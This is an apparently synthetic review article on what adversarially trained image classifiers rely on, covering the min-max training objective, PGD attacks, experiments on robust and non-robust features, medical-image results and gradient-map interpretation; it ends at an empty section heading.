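# What Adversarially Trained Image Classifiers Rely On: Evidence from Perturbation and Sensitivity Tests

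## Adversarial training and how to test what a classifier uses

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Standard training fits the network's weights to a large set of labelled photographs, but it doesn't specify which properties of the photographs the network should use. A picture of a cow contains the animal's outline, the texture of its hide, its colours and usually some grass, and any of these may be enough to get the label right. Researchers devised adversarial training to stop attackers from changing a network's answer with tiny alterations to the pixels. The question is whether it also changes which properties the network uses, and how to test this.

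Standard and adversarial training produce networks that perform comparably on ordinary pictures but very differently under attack. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, both ways on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The standard network labelled 94.5% of unaltered test images correctly, but 0% once an attacker had adjusted the pixels. The adversarially trained network scored 86.3% on unaltered images and 44.8% under attack. Newer robust classifiers do better under attack, even on harder images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list Swin-L, which scores 79.7% on clean pictures from the 1,000-class ImageNet collection and 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. Such scores show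 that the two kinds of network compute different functions, but not what each kind uses in a picture.

### The min-max objective

Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y of an image x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

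min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the highest loss that any change δ from the permitted set S can cause on one image. The outer minimum means that training seeks the weights that make this worst-case loss as low as possible on average over the data (E denotes the average).

In practice S contains every change whose size, measured by a norm, stays within an attack budget ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) drew 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Under the ℓ∞ budget, an attacker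 may change all of them by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Under the ℓ2 budget, an attacker may change one value by half its full range and leave the rest as they are, or change all 3,072 by about 2.3 steps each.

These two budgets differ in strength as well as in norm. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) convert an ℓ∞ budget to an ℓ2 budget by multiplying it by the square root of the number of pixel values. By that rule, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an ℓ2 budget of about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 used on the leaderboard. A comparison of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training that ignores this difference may only reflect how strong the training was, rather than which norm it used.

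Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
3. Take a step that raises the loss. For ℓ∞, add a fixed amount to every value with a positive gradient and subtract it from every value with a negative one. For ℓ2, move a fixed distance along the gradient itself.
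4. If the result has left the budget, project it back. For ℓ∞, clip each value to within ε of the original. For ℓ2, shrink the whole change to length ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the weights on the resulting image as though it were an ordinary training example.

The ℓ∞ version of steps 2 to 4 is x′ = Π(x + α · sign(∇L)), where Π is the projection and α is the step size. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, both on the 0–255 scale. Reznik and colleagues generated their images from four ImageNet classifiers that had three-step adversarial training at ε = 4/255.

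To test whether PGD comes close to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images, and it kept reaching nearly the same loss. This is decent evidence that a gradient-based attacker could not easily find much worse changes, though it cannot exclude isolated ones. The number of steps also matters, since networks trained against a single large step overfitted to that attack and showed no robustness to PGD.

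### Why the norm may change the evidence

A short derivation connects all this to gradients. For a small change δ the loss is nearly linear, so L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where g is the input gradient. The attacker wants g·δ as large as possible with the size of δ at most ε. The maximum is ε times what mathematicians call the dual norm of g, written ‖g‖\*, and so

worst-case loss ≈ clean loss + ε ‖g‖\*

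For an ℓ2 budget, the best δ points along the gradient, and the dual norm is the gradient's Euclidean length. For an ℓ∞ budget, the best δ changes every pixel value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. To first order, this raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, which is the ℓ1 norm. Adversarial training is therefore, to first order, standard training plus a penalty on the input gradient, measured in the dual of the attack norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the corresponding result for training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, where the penalty has weight ε/2.

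The ℓ1 penalty is large when a network depends slightly on very many pixels. The ℓ2 penalty is much smaller in that case, but large when the network depends strongly on a few. For example, a faint weave might separate two classes by shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 3 brightness steps. An ℓ∞ attacker who can change each value by up to 8 steps can cancel the weave and add its opposite. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 cannot fully cancel it, because the weave's ℓ2 length is about 0.65. If the classes instead differ by a small mark that shifts just four values by 0.1 each, or about 25 steps, the ℓ2 attacker can reverse it with a change of length 0.4, while the ℓ∞ attacker can only weaken it. Researchers call a pattern that still predicts the class after any permitted change a robust feature, and one that the attacker can reverse a non-robust feature. The weave is therefore robust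 to the ℓ2 attacker but not the ℓ∞ attacker, and the opposite is true of the mark. Whether trained networks depend on features in the way these calculations suggest has to be tested by experiment.

The approximation is exact only for vanishingly small budgets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the linear term dominated in their experiments, but Mądry and colleagues found that successful attacks aligned less with the gradient as the budget grew. Penalising the gradient on clean images, without an attacker, tests the approximation more directly. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) describes this method as competitive with adversarial training, but researchers widely came to regard it as much worse. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) attributes the poor results to non-smooth activation functions. In modern vision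 transformers, which use smooth ones, the penalty alone reached 52% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56% for three-step adversarial training. The linear account therefore seems to explain most, but not all, of the robustness that adversarial training gives those networks.

### Removing a cue and nudging it

Most of the evidence about what classifiers use comes from local tests, which change a particular image and record the effect on the output. There are two kinds of local test.

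Perturbation tests make a visible change aimed at one cue (a kind of image evidence, such as shape or colour) and measure the fall in accuracy. The experimenter may cover a region, blur out fine detail, cut the picture into tiles and shuffle them, or add noise to the background. These tests need no access to the network's internals, but *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) notes that each result holds for the exact modification made and may not carry over to another.

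Sensitivity tests use changes that are tiny, or as small as possible. One kind computes the input gradient and compares its size across regions or directions. Another measures the distance to the decision boundary, which is the smallest change in a chosen direction that flips the answer. To first order, the distance to the boundary with a rival class in a chosen direction is the gap between the winning score and the rival's, divided by the rate at which moving in that direction closes the gap. The gradient of the gap gives that rate. The shortest distance over all directions is the gap divided by the dual norm of its gradient. A smaller gradient therefore implies a more distant boundary only if the score gaps are comparable, which they may not be when one network is much more confident than the other.

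The two families do not always agree. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that several common gradient-based methods and one occlusion-based method are equivalent when the model behaves linearly and give different results otherwise. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a simple example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At the end point the gradient is zero, even though the change in input caused the entire rise in output.

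### Reliance, sensitivity and preference

Reliance, sensitivity and preference are separate quantities. Reliance is how much performance falls when a cue is removed or corrupted. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly in a given direction or region. Preference is which cue a classifier follows when two cues point to different classes.

An invented classifier sorts photographs of cats and dogs by adding up a score, where a positive total means cat. A clear outline adds +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and visible fur adds +2 or −2. Both contributions are constant near their full values, so slightly bending an outline doesn't change the score. The background tint, a number between −1 and 1 unrelated to the animal, is multiplied by 0.2 and added to the score. All 100 photographs in the test set show a clear outline, but only 40 are close enough to show the fur.

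- Erase the outlines, and the 40 close-ups stay correct while the other 60 fall to a coin toss on the background. Accuracy drops from 100% to about 70%. Erase the fur or the background instead and accuracy stays at 100%. The classifier relies on outline.
- Measure gradients on the intact photographs, and outline and fur both give zero. Only the background registers.
- Give a cat's outline a dog's fur, and the score is 1 − 2, plus or minus at most 0.2. The answer is dog every time, so the preference is for fur.

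Each measurement is correct, though each indicates a different cue. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise the same possibility for real networks. When cues conflict, a network may follow one because it is conspicuous, but rely on a different cue for ordinary recognition.

Preference scores also have a trap of their own. The usual one, shape bias, is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture of a conflicting image. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model naming the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one managing 80% and 20%. (Their own "sensitivity" is a different quantity from the one above: it measures how highly a model ranks the right class when an image carries one cue alone.)

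Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that the drop in accuracy on altered images depends both on how much the classifier relies on the suppressed cue and on how much class information the alteration destroyed. The second factor largely cancels out when a standard and a robust classifier are compared on the same altered images. It remains a problem for the claim that one classifier relies more on shape than on texture, because that claim compares different alterations, such as a heavy blur and a mild shuffle, which can destroy different amounts of class information.

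### What can imitate an effect of adversarial training

If a robust classifier loses less accuracy than a standard one when a blur removes texture, four differences between the networks other than the attacks used in training could produce that result.

The robust network usually has lower clean accuracy, so its accuracy has less room to fall. To correct for this, experimenters often divide each network's score by its clean accuracy, or score only the pictures that network got right beforehand. Neither method fully solves the problem, because each network is then tested on a different set of pictures, and the weaker network's set is probably easier. Zhang and Zhu added a better control, a deliberately undertrained standard network. On CIFAR-10 it reached 86.8% clean accuracy, close to the robust network's 86.3%, but still scored 0% under attack. Undertraining may itself change how a network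 uses cues.

Architecture could also explain some of the differences between robust and standard models. Bunzel found that the robust ImageNet models on RobustBench trail the best standard classifier in accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on average, but trail standard networks of matching architecture by only 8.5. Matching architectures could also shrink a difference in cue use.

Networks with the same architecture can still differ in their training recipe, which includes the augmentation (random alterations of training pictures), schedule, regularisation and starting weights. Reznik and colleagues' four classifiers faced the same attack at the same budget, but the ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule and a different optimiser, while the other three trained for 300 epochs with stronger augmentation. The ResNet-101 and Swin-L therefore differ in both architecture and recipe. The recipe alone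 can have a large effect. Burgert and colleagues tested two standard ResNet-50 networks on pictures cut into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled. The network trained with a basic recipe kept 28% of its accuracy, and the one trained with a modern recipe kept 62%.

Finally, the training data may differ, because some robust models train on extra images that introduce regularities not found in the usual set. In the same study, ResNet-50 networks trained with a common basic recipe depended more on colour when they learned from medical images and more on texture when they learned from aerial and satellite images.

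### Altered pictures as unfamiliar pictures

Covering part of a test picture with a black square removes information, but it also adds a black square, and a network that never saw such squares in training may fail for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with a constant value, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% on clean pictures to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on pictures with the same damage reached 63.5%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for the task.

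An altered image may be less familiar to one network than to another. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small patches of images and found that a ResNet-50 shifted towards labels such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze", as if it were classifying the mask. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and can skip some, mostly kept its answer when patches were dropped. The ResNet changed its answer far less often after retraining on images with missing patches.

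Adversarial training creates this kind of asymmetry because a robust classifier is trained entirely on images with small, noise-like changes, while a standard classifier is not. If the robust classifier stays more accurate when an experimenter adds noise to the background, it may depend less on the background, or it may just tolerate noise better. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with ordinary augmentation, because some recipes cut patches out of training images, which resembles shuffling patches at test time.

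Retraining both networks on the altered pictures would make those pictures similarly familiar to each, but the retrained networks would no longer be the ones under study. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes a less drastic remedy, filling the gap with content that is plausible given the rest of the picture. For photographs, this requires a good model of plausible content, and the filling can introduce new cues.

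## Training sets that keep only robust or only non-robust features

A classifier can gain accuracy by adding up many patterns that are each too faint to survive an attack. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a classification problem that shows this and is simple enough to solve on paper. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for such patterns in real photographs. They built training sets in which either mainly robust features or only non-robust features predict the label, and tested what a network could learn from each.

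### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

Each example in the toy problem has a label y, either +1 or −1, and d + 1 numbers. The first number equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d numbers are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. In this example, p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03.

A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so it has the wrong sign only when it falls more than three standard deviations short of that mean. A classifier that predicts the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses the strong feature.

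If an ℓ∞ attacker can change every number by up to 0.06, shifting each weak feature against the label moves the mean of the weak features' average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the average's accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The strong feature shrinks from 1 to 0.94 at worst, so it keeps its sign and is still right 95% of the time.

Combining the features more cleverly doesn't help much. In an attacked example with label +1 and a correct strong feature, the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. A clean example with label −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong looks exactly the same, so any classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong. Such attacked examples make up 95% of their class, while such clean examples make up only 5% of theirs. Giving up one percentage point of clean accuracy therefore raises accuracy under attack by at most 19 points. Tsipras and colleagues prove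 more generally that a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier that scores 99% on clean examples can't exceed 19% under attack. More training data would not change this, because the conflict is in the distribution.

They also prove that adversarial training finds the strong feature, at least when the classifier is linear (a support vector machine) and the weak features are slightly stronger, with η of at least 0.04 in this example. Standard training then gives more than 99% accuracy on clean inputs but less than 1% under attack, while adversarial training gives 95% on both.

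An ℓ2 attacker would have the opposite effect, as with the faint weave and the small mark. With a budget of 2, it could completely reverse the strong feature but lower each weak feature by only 0.02, so the weak features' average would still be right about 84% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues found something similar with linear classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The standard classifier gave weight even to weakly predictive pixels, while the robust one ignored pixels below some threshold of predictiveness. Standard training on just the more predictive pixels also produced a robust classifier. This suggests testing whether a deep network becomes robust when trained normally on data with the fragile features removed.

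### Defining a feature

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With labels of ±1 and a set Δ of permitted changes:

- f is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.
- f is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.
- f is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but the attacked average in the second definition is negative.

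In the toy problem, the rescaled average of the weak features has a usefulness of about 0.95, which the attacker reduces to −0.95. The strong feature's usefulness falls from 0.90 to 0.84 under attack.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that the usefulness under attack of a linear feature f(x) = a·x divided by the standard deviation of a·x is its ordinary usefulness minus ε‖a‖\*/sd(a·x), where ‖a‖\* is the dual norm from the gradient penalty. Directions in which images vary little are therefore the easiest to attack. When Goh plotted the main directions of variation for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, the fine-detail directions were both less useful and less robust to an ℓ2 attacker. No single direction was both useful and non-robust, so Goh had to combine many poor ones to get such a feature, much as in the toy problem.

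Goh also found a flaw in the definition of useful, non-robust features. A combination of a robust, useful feature and a non-robust, useless one can meet the definition, even though its predictive part is robust. A network with such a feature would be easy to attack without depending on any non-robust information.

Adversarial training need not drop a fragile feature entirely, as it does in the toy problem. Ilyas and colleagues also analyse two bell-shaped clouds of data with opposite means and the same variances. The best standard classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance. For small ℓ2 budgets, and in a slightly relaxed version of the problem, adversarial training learns the true means but replaces each variance s with

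s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where 1/λ grows with the budget. At 1/λ = 0.1, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19 and a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137. The weight on the high-variance direction drops by 16%, and the weight on the low-variance one by 93%. So even in theory, a robust classifier may keep some dependence on fragile patterns.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 from a network's features

Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter instead:

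1. Adversarially train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random, regardless of its label.
3. Adjust the pixels of the random image over 1,000 gradient steps, until it produces nearly the same activations as x in the robust network's last hidden layer.
4. Save the adjusted image with the label of x.

The random starting image is unrelated to the label, so whatever remains of it should not help a network predict the label. Only the features that the robust network computes should do that. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one, which produced a "non-robust" set. Those images still look like the random images they started from, so most seem mislabelled. They also made a version of each set that started from random noise.

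They then trained new networks and tested them on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, robust set started from noise | 84.1% | 48.3% | 29.4% |
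| Standard, non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Standard, non-robust set started from noise | 45.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust set gave real robustness, so the choice of training data affects robustness. Networks of other architectures gave the same results, which makes it unlikely that the images merely encode the original network's weights. But most of the robustness at the larger budget was lost, partly because the network failed to generalise. At a budget of 0.25, it scored 77% on the robust images it had trained on, 62% on unseen images made the same way, and 48% on ordinary test images.

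Later tests were harsher. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the robust set, trained a classifier on it, and attacked the classifier with AutoAttack. Its accuracy was about 19% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 12% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The ℓ2 result depended heavily on augmentation. Random flips and crops raised it from 8.2% to 19.5%, while clean accuracy rose only from 77.8% to 81.8%. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap at 8/255, with 61.6% accuracy for adversarial training and 2.0% for standard training on a robust set.

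Crawford and colleagues attribute this gap to non-robust features that survive in the supposedly robust images. Li and colleagues conclude that vulnerability doesn't come from the data alone. Both could be true, and in either case, training a new network on images built from an adversarially trained network's features doesn't reproduce all of the original network's robustness.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

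To test whether fragile patterns are enough on their own, Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a wrong target class, and made small changes to the pixels, within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, until a standard network classified the image as the target. They then relabelled the image as the target class. For example, an image that still looks like a dog to a person might now be labelled "frog".

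One version of the training set used randomly chosen target classes. The other always used the next class in the list, so every dog was labelled a frog. The fixed rule is the tougher test because a new network could do well on these training images by recognising dogs and calling them frogs, but it would then get nearly every ordinary test image wrong.

Networks trained on the random-target set scored 63.3% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, and those trained on the fixed-target set scored 43.7%. Guessing would score 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes, the scores were 87.9% and 64.4%. These networks had learned to recognise dogs from pictures of other things with tiny changes added. This is hard to explain unless the changes contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of dogs.

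The fixed-target experiment also tests which cue the network relies on more, because the visible animal and the fragile pattern both predict the training label but predict different labels at test time. The network gave the true label, which the fragile pattern predicts, on 43.7% of test images and the shifted label, which the visible animal predicts, on 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues generated the changes with a robust network instead, the result reversed, with 5.8% for the true label and 65.5% for the shifted one. Small changes made against a robust network contain little that another network can learn from.

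This also addresses the gap Goh identified in the definition. If the non-robust features were robust features mixed with useless noise, the attack would flip only the noise. The robust features would still be paired with the wrong label, so a network trained on the fixed-target set would fail on ordinary images.

### Bugs or features

The online journal Distill published six comments on these results, with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commenters, both initially sceptical, independently reproduced the relabelling experiments, and that no replication failed. Most of the disagreement was about how to interpret the experiments.

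The small changes may also strengthen robust features a little. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, and the attack then adds back a small correlation, which a network could learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier on ten features that he could prove were robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the random-target set, so leakage explains some of the 63.3%, and more flexible features might explain more. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet score.) When trained on the fixed-target set, it reached 6.8%, which is below chance. In that set, the robust feature starts out strongly correlated with the wrong label, and a change of 0.1 can't reverse the correlation.

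Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the experiment works without an attack. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, kept the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and labelled them with its incorrect predictions. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set. He interprets this as distillation, in which training one network on another's predictions transfers what the other has learned. In another version, a network trained only on pictures of clothing, labelled by a digit classifier, classified handwritten digits with 91% accuracy.

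In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that their explanation already involves copying a network's features, and that copying could produce a good classifier only if those features were useful. In Wallace's experiment, the information enters through the labels, which the first network chose, whereas in the fixed-target set a simple rule determines the labels, so the information has to be in the pixel changes. Wallace does show that learning from wrong labels is not by itself a sign of fragile features.

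Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made attacks that carry no useful features. He attacked one ResNet-18 while requiring that ten others, trained from different starting weights, still classify the images correctly. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacks fooled the target network 98.6% of the time. They transferred to a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD attacks. A network trained on a fixed-target set of these images scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, because it had learned to match the visible classes with the shifted labels.

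He also built a dataset of all-black and all-white images with a little pixel noise and 10% wrong labels. A simple classifier can separate black from white robustly. A ResNet-18 was still robust after one epoch of training, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of just 0.01 per pixel changed its prediction on almost every test image. This vulnerability came from overfitting, not from fragile features.

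Engstrom and colleagues accept that such bugs exist but claim that fixing them would not be enough, since ordinary attacks also exploit useful patterns. That claim has held up. The evidence that networks rely more on fragile patterns than on visible ones is weaker, and Nakkiran's own replication with ordinary PGD gave mixed results. With ℓ2 attacks at a budget of 2.5, his network scored 33.2% on the true labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones. With ℓ∞ attacks, it scored 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones, so it followed the visible class more often. Which patterns a network relies on more seems to depend on the attack and the set-up.

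Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each type of attack is by comparing how an ensemble of four similarly trained networks responds to an image before and after an attack on a fifth network. If the ensemble's answer barely changes, they count the attack as a bug. On standard networks, a sizeable share of the weakest successful attacks were bugs, while stronger attacks mostly changed features that the ensemble also used. Bugs were also easier to undo. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes restored the correct label for about 86% of images attacked with Nakkiran's method, but 95% of ordinary attacked images kept the wrong label.

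Adversarial training helped against both bugs and attacks that change features. On CIFAR-10, the attacker needed a budget of around 32/255 to substantially change a robust network's features, and small-budget bugs became much less effective. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains for weights whose neighbours also give a low loss, protected mainly against bugs. A network can therefore become harder to attack without changing the evidence it uses, so we can't tell from robust accuracy alone how much of the improvement comes from different features.

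### Do fragile patterns help other kinds of learning?

Li and colleagues object to calling these patterns useful. They trained networks on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using ordinary supervised learning, contrastive learning (matching altered copies of the same image), masked image modelling (filling in hidden patches) and diffusion (removing added noise). They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal features and divided its accuracy by the same method's accuracy on natural images. The lowest ratio among the four methods was 79% on the robust images and 31% on the non-robust images, although supervised learning still did well on the latter.

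The original non-robust patterns came from a supervised network, which gives supervised learning an advantage, so Li and colleagues also extracted patterns from networks trained with the other methods. Patterns from a contrastive network gave 60% accuracy under contrastive learning, but only 19% under supervised learning and 10% under masked image modelling. Contrastive patterns therefore also work poorly for the other methods, and each method seems to have non-robust patterns of its own.

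This is good evidence that the patterns are less general than outlines or colours, but it doesn't show that supervised classifiers ignore them. A supervised network may still base its answers on a shortcut that only supervised learning can exploit.

### Medical images, clean and corrupted

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether medical images, like photographs of animals and vehicles, contain many fragile patterns. They repeated the random-target experiment on five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. The tasks use tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). Every network was a WRN-16-8, a wide residual network, and took 32 × 32 images as input. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255,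 and the scores are balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally.

Networks trained only on relabelled, attacked images beat chance on all five tasks. They reached 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Because the targets were random, the leakage that Goh found could explain some of this accuracy, and Mouton and colleagues did not run the fixed-target version. Leakage is less of a concern for the chest X-ray result because that task has only two classes. A wrong label is always the opposite one, so the visible signs of disease are paired with the wrong label throughout training.

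Mouton and colleagues then trained robust networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against keeping the same answer under attack. The standard networks had the same architecture and most of the same training techniques, and each network had its own search for good settings, so the comparison controls for more than most do. Under AutoAttack, networks trained on all features or on fragile patterns alone fell to essentially 0%. The robust networks scored as follows:

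| Task | Robust network, clean images | Robust network, AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| OctMNIST | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| OrganSMNIST | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| BreastMNIST | 74.8% | 64.8% |

On clean images, the robust networks scored 2 to 12 percentage points lower than the standard ones. The standard network reached 88.6% on tissue slides and 82.9% on retinal scans, about 12 and 10 points higher than the robust networks. Doubling the perturbation budget to 8/255 slightly lowered the robust networks' scores on clean images but did not change the overall pattern.

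The order reversed on MedMNIST-C, which contains the same test images damaged by blur, noise, compression, altered contrast and other changes. Averaged over the types of damage, the robust network scored 45.8% on tissue slides, compared with 24.9% for the standard one, and 60.9% compared with 27.7% on retinal scans. It did better on every task except chest X-rays. Networks that had learned only fragile patterns fell to just above chance on every task except chest X-rays, where they still did well.

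Mouton and colleagues conclude that fragile patterns improve accuracy on familiar images and reduce it on damaged ones. The first claim is plausible, although adversarial training changes more than the features a network uses, so some of the lost accuracy may have other causes. The second claim is less certain because the robust networks may simply tolerate noise and compression better. None of the networks were trained on the types of damage in MedMNIST-C, and Mouton and colleagues say such training might have narrowed the gap. They also note that artificially damaged images are not the same as images from another hospital, and that they tested only one type of network on small images.

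Non-robust features may sometimes cause a network to misclassify even unperturbed images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of ordinary test images on which robust models outperform standard ones, and attributes the standard models' errors to non-robust features. Any two networks that make different mistakes will have some images that only the less accurate one classifies correctly, so the existence of such a set does not by itself show that non-robust features caused the errors.

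### Fragile is not the same as textured

These experiments give no evidence that robust features are shapes and non-robust features are textures. The two terms describe only whether a pattern survives a small change to the image. A zebra's stripes are a texture, but their contrast is far too high for an attacker who can change each pixel by only 8 brightness steps to erase them. The same attacker might be able to remove the outline of a white cat on snow, even though an outline is a shape. Background can also be a robust feature, since a green field stays green after such a small change, and in some datasets adversarial training makes a classifier depend on background more.

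The robust training set doesn't show which visible cues a robust network relies on either, because its images mix outline, colour, coarse texture, background and whatever else the network computed. Tsipras and colleagues also published gradient pictures in which robust networks seem to respond to parts of the image that people find meaningful, but gradients measure sensitivity, not reliance. The relabelling experiments show that standard networks can classify photographs using patterns people can't see, but they don't identify the visible cues that a robust network uses instead.

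## Gradient maps and whether they show what the classifier uses

An input gradient has one number for every pixel value, so it can be displayed as a picture the same size as the photograph. Tsipras and colleagues displayed gradients for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, only clipping extreme values and rescaling the rest. The gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of robust networks followed the edges of the object. These pictures do not establish that robust networks classify by outline and standard networks by something else. Tsipras and colleagues called their experiments exploratory, and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, notes that claims about robust networks' alignment with human vision rest mostly on visualisations.

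A clean map supports that conclusion only if large gradients mark the pixels the network depends on, and in the invented cat-and-dog classifier they did not. A map can also look convincing without describing the network at all. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) cites earlier work in which some mapping methods behaved like edge detectors and produced similar pictures even after researchers had randomised the network's weights. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) points out that plain gradients pass this randomisation test. Their structure therefore comes from what the network has learned, but passing the test does not show that large gradients mark the pixels the network depends on.

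### Plain gradients and SmoothGrad

The plain gradient map of a picture x is the input gradient ∇f(x) of one output f. Tsipras and colleagues used the loss as the output, while many others use the score of the predicted class. Shah and colleagues got similar results with both.

Because the plain gradients of standard networks are so noisy, researchers often average them over noisy copies of the picture. This is SmoothGrad, which Zhang and Zhu also used to compare standard and robust networks:

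SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) Σ ∇f(x + εₙ)

Each εₙ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise, and N is usually about 50. Averaging the gradients gives the gradient of the averaged score, so for large N a SmoothGrad map is the plain gradient map of a different classifier, one that averages the scores over many noisy copies of the picture. This averaging is also a way to make a classifier more robust.

SmoothGrad can therefore make a standard network look more like a robust one than it is. Bansal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps from a standard ResNet-50 with plain gradient maps from a robust one, keeping both networks fixed. As they increased the number of noisy copies, the structural similarity between the maps rose by a factor of up to 1.4. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, raised it from 0.239 to 0.377.

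### Alignment between gradient and image

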